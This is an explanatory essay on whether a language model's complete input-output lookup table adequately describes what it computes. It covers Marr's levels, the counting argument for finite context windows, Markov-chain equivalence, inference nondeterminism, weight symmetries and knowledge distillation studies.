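# Whether a Lookup Table Adequately Describes What a Language Model Computes

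## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large models of this kind to write text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it. A lookup table is a list that pairs every possible input with its output, like a multiplication table. A model accepts only so much text at a time, and that text comes from a limited stock of pieces, so the model can receive only finitely many different inputs. In principle, someone could list every input with the model's output, and the list would cover everything the model does. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the list would also adequately describe what the model *computes*.

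### Two ways to multiply digits

The disagreement arises even for devices small enough for a pocket calculator. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta describes two chips that multiply any two digits from 0 to 9. One is a read-only memory with 100 cells containing precomputed products. Cell (7, 8) holds 56, for example, so the chip only has to turn the two digits into an address and read the cell. The other chip stores no products and calculates them by shifting and adding. Since 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, it can multiply 8 by 7 by shifting 8 one binary place to get 16 and two places to get 32. It then adds 8 and 16 to get 24, and adds 32 to get 56. By the post's rough count, the memory needs about 3,000 transistors and the arithmetic circuit about 1,500.

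The two chips give the same output for all 100 input pairs, including 56 for 7 × 8, but one multiplies and the other fetches a product that somebody worked out earlier. It is natural to say they compute the same thing if computing is a matter of which output goes with which input, and that they don't if computing is something a device does. People who give opposite answers can agree about the wiring and the outputs while disagreeing about how much of the device an account of its computation has to cover.

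A system's *complete table* is just the list of every possible input with the system's output for it. The list doesn't specify what machinery, if any, reads it. As julianrdcosta points out, an abstract table has no behaviour until someone puts it into hardware, and the hardware then follows a procedure of its own, decoding the address and reading the cell.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work on *tokens*, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take as input at once. Pythia-12b, an openly available model that julianrdcosta uses as an example, has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048. For any string that fits in the window, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Together, these probabilities are the *next-token distribution*. For example,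 a model that receives "To be or not to" might give its highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called *weights*, to turn the string into the distribution. Training adjusts the weights gradually, over millions or billions of examples, to improve the model's predictions. The question about tables concerns a model whose weights have stopped changing. In one pass, such a model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then sends these lists through a series of layers, and each layer uses its weights to revise them, partly by mixing in information from other tokens in the string. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" can take in information from "class". After the last layer, the model converts the result into a next-token distribution.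 The pass does not change the weights, so the same string produces the same distribution each time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Choosing a token from the distribution, often partly at random, is a separate step after the pass.

The *input-output map* of a model is the function from input strings to next-token distributions, regardless of how it is calculated. The complete table for this function has one row for each string, which is far too many rows to exist physically. People who run the model only ever see a small part of the complete table, called a *sampled table*.

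### Functions and algorithms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts two uses of the word "function", and the difference matters here. In set theory, a function is a set of ordered pairs, each an argument with its value, and two functions are identical exactly when they contain the same pairs. In the lambda calculus, a notation that logicians and computer scientists use for defining and applying functions, a function is a rule for getting from the argument to the value. For example, *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1 give the same value for every *x*, so they define the same set of pairs, but it is far from clear that they are the same rule.

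Writers usually avoid the ambiguity by keeping "function" for the set of pairs and using *algorithm* for a step-by-step procedure that calculates it. The two chips then compute the same function with different algorithms. Sorting is the standard example in computer science, and *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* uses it too. Quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list, but quicksort repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger items around a chosen one, while mergesort sorts two halves and merges them.

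It is easy to define when two procedures share a function. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) gives the standard condition: for two machines *M*₁ and *M*₂ and a set *N* of inputs, *M*₁(*n*) = *M*₂(*n*) for every *n* in *N*. When *N* is infinite, no general method can decide whether the condition holds. When *N* is finite one can simply compare all the outputs, which for the chips takes 100 comparisons. The same paper calls this the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. (A chip that shifts, adds, then adds 5 and takes it away again is one more.)

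It is much harder to say when two algorithms are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise criterion captures the ordinary idea. One of their cases is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A version with division, applied to 21 and 6, takes the remainder 3, finds that 3 divides 6 and stops. A version with subtraction reduces 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then subtracts 3 from 6, and stops because the two numbers are equal. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one algorithm at two levels of detail. The difference disappears if a programmer writes both versions for a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction.

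Another of their examples compares a decision tree with what is in effect a lookup table. The first program is a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, so a run asks six of them and then reads off a stored result. The second has a separate rule for every possible combination of answers to all 63 questions, which makes 2⁶³ rules. Blass and colleagues count the two programs as the same algorithm if the description records only the states before and after a single step, because both then go from question to result in one step. If the amount of work matters, they say, the description has to include it, for instance by recording which answers the program has consulted.

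The distinction between a function and an algorithm still holds, but a description of "the algorithm" inside a language model is incomplete until someone specifies which steps count.

### Marr's three levels

The most common framework for sorting out such descriptions comes from the study of vision. Marr's *Vision* (1982) uses a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one needs to understand a device. The top level is what the device does and why. The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7, whether the numbers are in binary or Roman numerals. The middle level is how the device does this, through a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm that works on them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm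 as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs the more or less standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

Applied to language models, the levels describe what the model computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical or numerical form in which it carries out that procedure. A lookup table describes the top level, what the model computes. *Neural Language Models* (irhum, 2022) identifies estimating next-token probabilities as the abstract computation that any model of this type performs, whether it uses a lookup table or a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

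Even at the top level, though, a table supplies only half of what Marr wanted. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have overlooked the "why" in "what the device does and why". A complete list of sums would show that the cash register pairs (3, 4) with 7, but not why a shop needs a machine that adds prices rather than multiplying them. Marr's explanation starts from what the shop requires: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. Someone with the table could check row by row that the order of the numbers makes no difference, but would not learn why that matters.

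The obvious place to look for a language model's "why" is its training, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) starts there, reasoning from the training objective to the behaviour of the finished system. But that objective does not completely describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A table avoids this particular mistake because it records the finished model's outputs, regardless of the training objective.

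The weights are harder to place. irhum puts the choice between a table and a neural network at the middle level, and the computer code and hardware at the bottom, but concedes that one person's implementation can be another's computation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* puts the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the bottom. Both placements seem defensible. The weights fix every multiplication and addition in a pass, which is a kind of procedure, but when people ask how a model does something, they usually aren't asking for a list of several billion arithmetic steps.

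Marr's name for the top level, "computational theory", can also mislead, because it makes it sound as if a table must by definition capture the computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, instead calls the input-output mapping "behavioural" and uses "computational functional" for the information processing in between, which is Marr's middle level. We therefore can't decide whether a table is enough from which level is called "computational".

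### Two claims that share a phrase

People who call a language model "just a giant lookup table" may be making either of two claims. One is the mathematical claim that the model's input-output map can be written as a table. The other is the *retrieval hypothesis*, the empirical claim that models succeed mainly by retrieving or blending cases close to their training data. Millière and Buckner describe two versions of this hypothesis. In the blunt version, models memorise their training text and repeat it, which Millière and Buckner reject because models produce text that their training data do not contain. In the more careful version, which they treat as a serious position, models interpolate between memorised examples and fail on inputs unlike anything in training.

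The shift-and-add chip shows that the mathematical claim can hold without retrieval. It stores no products, yet its complete table has 100 rows, like the memory chip's. Learning systems show the same thing. Suppose someone trains two programs on 60 of the 100 digit products and holds back the other 40, including 7 × 8. The first program stores the products it saw and answers a new pair with the product of a neighbouring pair, so for 7 × 8 it might return 49, from 7 × 7. The second learns to shift and add, and returns 56. The retrieval hypothesis is true of the first program and false of the second. Both programs have a complete table of 100 rows, and the tables differ in the row for 7 × 8.

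The mathematical claim is therefore compatible with any outputs. It gives no reason to expect a model to fail on new inputs, and success on them is not evidence against it. The retrieval hypothesis does have consequences for new inputs, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

People may conflate the claims partly because both are true in a famous thought experiment. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block imagines a machine that holds a one-hour typed conversation by finding the exchange so far in a store of sensible conversations and giving the next line. Programmers thought of every reply in advance, so the machine has a table and also works by retrieval. Block says it "has the intelligence of a jukebox". Millière and Buckner bring up the same machine but deny that language models are literally like it.

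Apart from the retrieval hypothesis, which is a separate matter, there are three views about what the complete table leaves out. The first is that the input-output map is all that a model computes. This is close to Frances Egan's reading of Marr, which Shagrir and Bechtel summarise as the view that a theory of what a system computes is a mathematical characterisation of a function. The second is that a computation includes the steps that produce the output, so two systems with identical tables can compute differently. Block similarly judges his machine by how it processes information, not by its replies. The third is that the right account describes learned patterns, which are the rules, heuristics or features that a model acquires in training and that we can state without going through its weights one at a time.

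## Why a model with a finite context window has an equivalent table

All three views accept that the complete table exists, and the argument for that needs only a little counting.

### The counting argument

Take a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens. It can receive *T* different inputs of one token, *T*² inputs of two tokens, and so on up to *T*ᴷ inputs that fill the window. The total number of possible inputs is

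*N* = *T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᴷ = *T*(*T*ᴷ − 1)/(*T* − 1),

which is finite. With fixed weights, each input leads to exactly one next-token distribution, and a distribution is a list of *T* probabilities. A table with *N* rows can therefore hold every input next to its distribution. A device that finds the row for an input and returns the probabilities in it will match the model on every input the model can receive.

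The argument depends on the limit on input length. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, with no maximum length. Even a vocabulary with the single token *a* gives infinitely many such strings (*a*, *aa*, *aaa*, ...), and no finite table can list them all. A model with a context window takes at most *K* tokens per pass, so its table only needs entries for strings of up to *K* tokens.

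### Generating text by repeated lookup

A program has to run the model once for each token to write a paragraph. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that the table also covers this process.

A Markov chain moves between states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Here the states are the *N* possible inputs. If the current string is shorter than the window, the next state is that string plus the new token. If the string fills the window, the program adds the new token at the end and drops the earliest one. For example, with a window of three, adding 1 to 01 gives 011, and adding 0 to that gives 110, because 0110 is too long. The model receives both 1110 and 0110 as 110, so they use the same row.

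Zekri and colleagues put the probabilities of all these moves in a square grid, called a transition matrix, with one row and one column for each state. Most entries are zero because a string can lead to only *T* others in one step. With two tokens and a window of three, the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which 28 can be above zero. Those 28 entries are the probabilities in the complete table, arranged differently. A program with only the table could therefore generate text just as the model does, by looking up the current string's row, picking a token, forming the next string and repeating.

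In this Markov chain, the state is the whole window, so a token 2,000 places back can still affect the next one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model a *K*-th order Markov chain, meaning that the next token depends on up to *K* earlier ones. The name "Markov chain" can mislead, because people also use it for simple text generators that choose each word based only on the previous one.

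### A table with fourteen rows

Zekri and colleagues illustrate their result with a model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained it on a sequence in which each new digit is the parity of the previous three, meaning 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. (The paper's wording gives 0 in both cases, which must be a misprint.) If the last three digits are *a*, *b* and *c*, the rule takes one line:

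next digit = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. As a table, the rule takes eight rows:

| Last three digits | Sum | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 |

The difference in length is small here, but it grows quickly. A parity rule for the last 20 digits would still fit on one line, while its table would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows.

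These eight rows describe the ideal rule. The trained model's table has six more rows, for the inputs 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are too short for the rule because it adds three digits. The model also gives both possible next digits some probability, whereas the rule makes the next digit certain.

Training may not have covered all eight full-length rows. The training sequence had 40 digits, which gives 37 examples of three digits followed by a fourth, but any sequence that follows the parity rule soon repeats itself. One that starts with 001 continues 0011001100… and contains only the windows 001, 011, 110 and 100. One that starts with 010 contains two different windows, and one that starts with 000 or 111 contains one. The 37 examples can therefore include at most four of the eight rows, and the model's probabilities in the remaining rows come from how it generalises.

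Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a notebook in 2023 with a model of the same size, trained on a different sequence. Chiao (2023), in *[译] GPT 是如何工作的*, translated it into Chinese. In Karpathy's training sequence, 111101111011110, the digit after 101 is always 1, and after 50 training steps the model gave 1 a probability of 79% there. The digit after 111 is 0 as often as it is 1, and the model gave them probabilities of 55% and 45%. The window 000 never occurs in the sequence, yet the model made 1 about three times as likely as 0 to come next. Karpathy attributes this to the built-in tendencies of the model's design, and adds that larger models depend on such tendencies constantly, because almost every input they receive in use is new. The complete table would include rows for both 101 and 000, without showing that only 101 occurred in training.

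The rows also determine the probability of longer texts. In Karpathy's model, the probability that 111 is followed by two more 1s is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, because the window is 111 at both steps. A finite table can therefore assign probabilities to texts of any length.

Zekri and colleagues also use the form of the table to prove that, if every token always has some chance of coming next, the chain eventually settles into a pattern where the share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on the prompt. How soon this happens depends on the *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. Their small model took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. The proof doesn't use anything the model has learned, so it applies equally to a model with random weights, and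 we learn little from it about any particular language model.

### How large the tables are

Karpathy's model has 12,656 weights, while its complete table contains only 28 probabilities, so at this scale the table is a much shorter description. The table becomes the longer description as the vocabulary and window grow, because it has roughly *T*ᴷ rows and *T*ᴷ⁺¹ probabilities.

| Model | Tokens (*T*) | Window (*K*) | Rows | Probabilities |
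|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token model | 2 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-3 | 50,257 | 2,048 | 1.1 × 10⁹⁶²⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁹⁶³² |
| Pythia-12b | 50,688 | 2,048 | 4.4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁹⁶⁴⁰ |
| Model with a million-token window | about 100,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵ |

For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Zekri and colleagues report about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries in the transition matrix, in agreement with the calculation here. They compare this with the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in GPT-3's training data. Each training token provides at most one example of what follows a particular input, so the training data could contain examples for at most about one row in 10⁹⁶¹⁶.

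For Pythia-12b, julianrdcosta estimates that the table would take 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. That figure is right if each probability takes 8 bytes, a common size for high-precision numbers. The model itself takes about 40 gigabytes (4 × 10¹⁰ bytes), by the same post's estimate.

Several developers now offer models with context windows of about a million tokens. Pethkar and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size and a million-token window, the table would have 10^5,000,000 rows. Writing out that number in ordinary digits would fill a book of more than a thousand pages.

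A single input is small by comparison, since a full GPT-3 window fits in about 4 kilobytes, or 32,000 bits. The table is so large because 32,000 bits can form about 2³²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and each needs its own row. The counting argument works the same way for 10⁹⁶²⁸ rows as for 14, so whether the table's size affects its adequacy is a separate dispute.

### What has to stay fixed

The argument assumes that the weights have stopped changing. Before training, Karpathy's model gave a 1 after 101 a probability of 55%, compared with 79% after 50 steps. A model in training therefore has a succession of tables, one for each setting of its weights. (The neuroscientist Erik Hoel relies on frozen weights in an argument that language models are not conscious.)

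The rows also have to contain distributions rather than the tokens a program picks from them. A chatbot can answer the same question in two ways because the program samples twice from the same distribution. Settings such as temperature change the distribution before the program samples from it, so each combination of settings has its own table. Pethkar and colleagues handle this by counting the settings as part of the distribution. Computers normally produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called a seed, so someone who knew the row, the sampling method and the seed could work out which token the program would pick.

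It is harder to guarantee that the arithmetic gives the same result each time. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

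Companies that run language models usually process several users' requests together, in a *batch*, to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software divides up its sums to suit the size of the batch. This changes the order of the additions, so the same request can be rounded differently depending on how many others arrive with it. The small differences carry through the layers and from one token to the next. They can change a token even when the program always picks the most probable one, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that this happens only when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

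Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The team sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the team had not fully optimised the code.

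Hardware also affects a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy and length of a model's answers varied between combinations when the software stored numbers in a common 16-bit format. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. Comparing answers misses some of the variation, because a probability can change without changing which token is most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies variation in the token probabilities themselves, which are the entries of the table.

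This variation is not random in the way that sampling is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed makes sampling repeatable but does not affect rounding. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the server gives the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A user sees variation only because other people's requests change.

There are several ways to keep the equivalence. One is to define the model's map by exact arithmetic and treat every real machine as an approximation to it. Exact probabilities usually have infinitely many decimal places, so a finite table would have to round them to a chosen precision. Another is to fix the order of the additions, as Thinking Machines Lab did, so that one system on one kind of hardware has one table. A third is to add the batch and the hardware to the input column, which makes the table much larger but still finite.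 Variation between batches therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it makes "the model's table" ambiguous, because the same weights can have slightly different tables on different systems. Anyone comparing a table with a model has to specify the system.

### Tools, memory and further training

Many systems built on language models can search the web, run programs or keep notes in a file. Karpathy remarks in the notebook that the finite-state analysis soon breaks down once signals arrive from outside, such as results from a search tool. These signals affect which state follows another, but they don't change any row of the table. Suppose a model requests today's weather in Paris, and a program pastes the forecast into the text. The model's next input includes the forecast, and the table already has a row for that input, as it does for every other possible forecast. But the table can't determine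 which of those inputs will come next, because that depends on the forecast the program supplies.

External memory has a similar effect. If a model can save notes and read them later, two conversations with the same text in the window can develop differently because the saved notes differ. To describe the whole system, a table would need a row for each combination of window and notes. The number of combinations is finite if the size of the notes is limited. Otherwise it is infinite, and the counting argument no longer applies to the whole system. It still applies to each pass, because the model can only use a note once the note's tokens are in its window.

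Continued training changes the table's rows. Pethkar and colleagues study a special case in which developers add new tokens to a finished model, such as a name that has recently become common. In their framework, new tokens create new states, and a model "forgets" when training on new material changes the probabilities it had before. Adding a third token to the two-token model would increase its table from 14 rows to 39 (3 + 9 + 27). Their proposed method adjusts only the numbers that represent the new tokens, so inputs made up of old tokens keep the same relative probabilities among old tokens. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this. In both cases, the model has a complete table again as soon as training stops.

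### Every digital device with bounded input has a table

Like the shift-and-add chip, a language model can have an equivalent table without storing it, and models of ordinary size don't store theirs. Pythia-12b's 40 gigabytes of weights, for example, have no room for a separate entry for each of 10⁹⁶³⁵ inputs. The two-token model might store its table, since its 12,656 weights could easily hold 28 probabilities, but only examining the weights could show whether they do.

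A model could still work in a table-like way without storing every row, for instance by counting which tokens have followed which. Zekri and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, sequences generated by Markov chains and comparing its predictions with those of a method that counts how often each move has occurred so far. The two did about equally well with three states, but the model was more accurate on a 700-state sequence that imitated a particle drifting at random. Counting is useless for positions the particle has not yet visited, whereas a model that expects small movements can make a good guess. The result suggests that Gemma was not merely counting the moves in its prompt, but it does not show what the model did instead.

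The counting argument can't help with that question because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. Zekri and colleagues deliberately leave the internal structure unspecified, so their result covers any network that takes a limited number of tokens and outputs probabilities. The basic argument is more general still, since it requires only a finite set of inputs and an output determined by the input. A pocket calculator, a spell-checker with a limit of 2,000 characters and a program that suggests a move for any chess position all meet those conditions.

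Devices with memory also have equivalent tables, if the input includes the contents of the memory. Karpathy compares a computer to a system of this kind, with a memory full of bits and a processor that determines how each arrangement of them leads to the next. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 41 billion possible arrangements, so its table would be far larger than that of a language model with a million-token window. If having an equivalent table showed that a system only looks things up, then a laptop simulating next week's weather would also only be looking things up.

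## The view that the input-output map is all a model computes

People who think the memory chip and the arithmetic circuit compute the same thing already hold a version of the first view. They think everything beyond the input-output map concerns how a system gets its outputs.

### What its holders say

The view has a precedent in computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. A function counts as computable if some procedure, no matter which, gives the right value for every argument. In the 1930s logicians proposed several different definitions of a procedure, including the lambda calculus and Turing's machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. These definitions all cover exactly the same functions. Logicians could see this only by ignoring the steps, because a Turing machine and a lambda expression that both add share almost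 no steps.

It is debatable how much this precedent proves. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that another of these definitions, the recursive functions, captures the computable functions "extensionally", as sets of input-output pairs, but they deny that it is a model of computation. Computability theory may also ignore steps simply because it studies whether a function can be computed at all. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory a problem requires, have to count them.

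In machine learning, the clearest statement of this view comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They think people tend to equate a trained network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the network could change form and keep that knowledge. They suggest treating the knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" (a vector is a list of numbers). This mapping includes the probability the network assigns to every possible answer. A network that labels pictures may assign a tiny probability to a photo of a BMW being a garbage truck, but one still many times greater than the probability of it being a carrot. These small probabilities show how the network generalises, so a table of only its top answers would leave out much of what it has learned.

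Egan (2017) defends a related idea about brains in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. A *function-theoretic explanation* names a mathematical function that a mechanism computes, then explains why computing it gives the organism a certain ability in its normal surroundings. For example, people can hold their eyes still at any position for twenty seconds or more, even in darkness, so the brain must keep track of where the eyes are pointing. On one well-known model, a network in the brainstem does this by adding up the velocities of past eye movements, which is mathematical integration. Egan says that naming the function makes sense of what might otherwise be a "heterogeneous collection of input–output pairs". The function also predicts outputs for inputs nobody has tried, and it applies to very different machinery, as when a brain and a pocket calculator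 both add, though they almost certainly use different algorithms.

Egan says a computational model is incomplete until someone specifies the algorithm and the hardware as well as the function. In a reply to critics, *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she again asks for both the abstract function and the causal structure that realises it. The view that the input-output map is all a model computes relies only on her claim about *what* a system computes. People who hold this view can deny that the algorithm's steps are part of what a language model computes and still agree that the steps help to explain it. They can even agree that intelligence depends on those steps, as Block argued against behaviourism.

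In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir suspects that computation is more closely connected to what a system's states represent than Egan allows. If so, a table that lists only token strings might be incomplete even as an account of what the model computes.

### Reordering the hidden units

An argument for the view starts from the fact that some changes to a network's weights make no difference to its outputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that is convenient for showing this. It takes four digits, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the pairs (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₃, *x*₄) are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. Between the input and the output are two layers of four *hidden units*, each of which calculates one number and passes it on. The units in the first layer compute

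*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)
*h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

The first unit in the second layer multiplies these four numbers by the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. For the input 1000, the first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 0, so the total is 1.

Now suppose someone swaps the first and third units of the first layer, together with their weights. The input 1000 then gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The weights in the next layer have moved too, and are now −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the total is again 1. The same thing happens for every input and every unit in the second layer, because each sum has the same terms as before in a different order. (This leaves rounding aside.)

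Four units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. No two of these units have the same incoming weights, so each ordering gives a different list of weights, but all 24 lists produce the same 16-row table. The second hidden layer can also be ordered in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 lists altogether. A single layer of 1,000 units would give about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ lists.

Other changes don't involve reordering. If someone doubles the weights going into one of these units and halves the weights coming out, the outputs stay the same, and any positive number works as well as 2. Infinitely many lists of weights therefore share one table. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, treats networks that differ only in such ways as functionally equivalent. (Whether someone could recover the weights from the outputs, apart from these differences,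 is a separate question.)

An engineer can renumber a network's units without changing what it computes, so at least some facts about the weights, such as which unit comes first, are not facts about the computation.

The first view goes much further, treating every difference that leaves the table unchanged as irrelevant. Reordering the units can't justify that. All 24 networks carry out the same subtractions and additions, so people who think a computation includes its steps can ignore the order too. Geiger and colleagues in effect do this. They match the network to a simple circuit with one intermediate result for whether *x*₁ equals *x*₂ and another for whether *x*₃ equals *x*₄. In the original network, the first result corresponds to whether the first and second units have the same value. After the swap, the network still matches the circuit, but the first result corresponds to whether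 the second and third units have the same value.

Showing that the steps are also unnecessary would require two systems with the same table but different steps. The two multiplying chips meet this condition, but the two sides disagree about whether they compute the same thing. The argument therefore shows that a full list of weights contains too much detail, but not how much of that detail to remove.

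### Distillation

If a network's knowledge is its map, then copying the map into a different network should transfer the knowledge. Engineers routinely try this through *distillation*, in which they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run.

In the version that Hinton and colleagues introduced, engineers run the teacher on a set of inputs and record its probabilities, which gives them a sampled table. They raise the temperature so that the small probabilities are large enough to affect training. Then they adjust the student's weights until its probabilities at the same temperature are close to the teacher's. After training, the student runs at the normal temperature. The procedure uses the teacher's weights only to run the teacher.

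Hinton and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images, while a smaller network made 146 after ordinary training. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. They then trained a student on images that included no 3s. The teacher's probabilities for these images still carried information about 3s, such as which 2s look a little like a 3. The student got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right. Most of its errors came from a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. After the team adjusted that number, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test images, which inflates the result somewhat.

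They also distilled ten separately trained speech-recognition networks into a single student network. The ten together classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, the student 60.8%, and a network of the student's size trained in the ordinary way 58.9%. This fits well with the view that the input-output map is all a model computes, since the student learned from the ten networks' averaged outputs and copied none of their weights.

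The experiment with the missing 3s is less straightforward because the sampled table had no rows for images of 3s. A program that only stored the table would have had no output for those images. The student still produced outputs for them, and these depended on its design and training as well as on the teacher's outputs.

### How closely students match their teachers

A student can do well at a task without being a good copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured students' accuracy separately from their agreement with the teacher. On an easy digit-recognition task, students gave the teacher's answer for more than 99% of new images. On a harder task, sorting small photographs into 100 categories, the best of several training methods reached 86% agreement.

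A student can fail to match its teacher even when it is large enough to do so. In one test, the student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible (the teacher's own weights would have been one), yet the two agreed on only about 77% of new images. Much longer training raised agreement to only 83%, even on the images used for training. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights, with the teacher's making up at least 37.5%. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the training procedure fails to find a copy that exists. This is a limitation of distillation, and it doesn't count against the claim that the teacher's input-output map is what it computes.

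Agreement can also arise without copying, because two accurate models will often give the same right answer. Stanton and colleagues found that a teacher's own students often agreed with it only slightly more than students of a *different* teacher did. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) controlled for this across more than 4,000 models. In one control, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every category, which carry no information about the teacher. These students often improved the most. Real teachers did make students more like themselves in some settings, but often only slightly. Where the effect was larger, it tended to be stronger for the teacher's wrong answers than for its right ones. Most of these models classified images or sounds, and the language models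 were very small and trained on Shakespeare.

Results for larger language models are also mixed. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Average scores for the smallest rose by up to 10%, but on mathematical problems a student's accuracy had no statistically significant relation to how often it gave the teacher's answer. The students' written reasoning did not reliably follow the teacher's, but the study measured this by overlap in wording, so it would have missed the same reasoning in different words.

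More recent work often uses *on-policy distillation*, in which the student generates its own text and the teacher supplies a next-token distribution at each point. The student is therefore trained on the rows of the table that it reaches. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, compared this method with ordinary training on the teacher's written answers, using a student with 8 billion weights and a teacher with 32 billion.

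| Student | Same most probable token as teacher | Divergence from teacher's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | – | 0.01701 |
| After training on the teacher's answers | 94.25% | 0.01720 |
| After on-policy distillation | 93.82% | 0.01468 |

The divergence covers the 20 most probable tokens and is zero when the distributions are identical. The student that shared the teacher's first choice more often was further from the teacher than the other student was in the rest of the distribution, and slightly further than it had been before training. Each student's figures come from text it wrote itself, so the students were not compared on identical rows.

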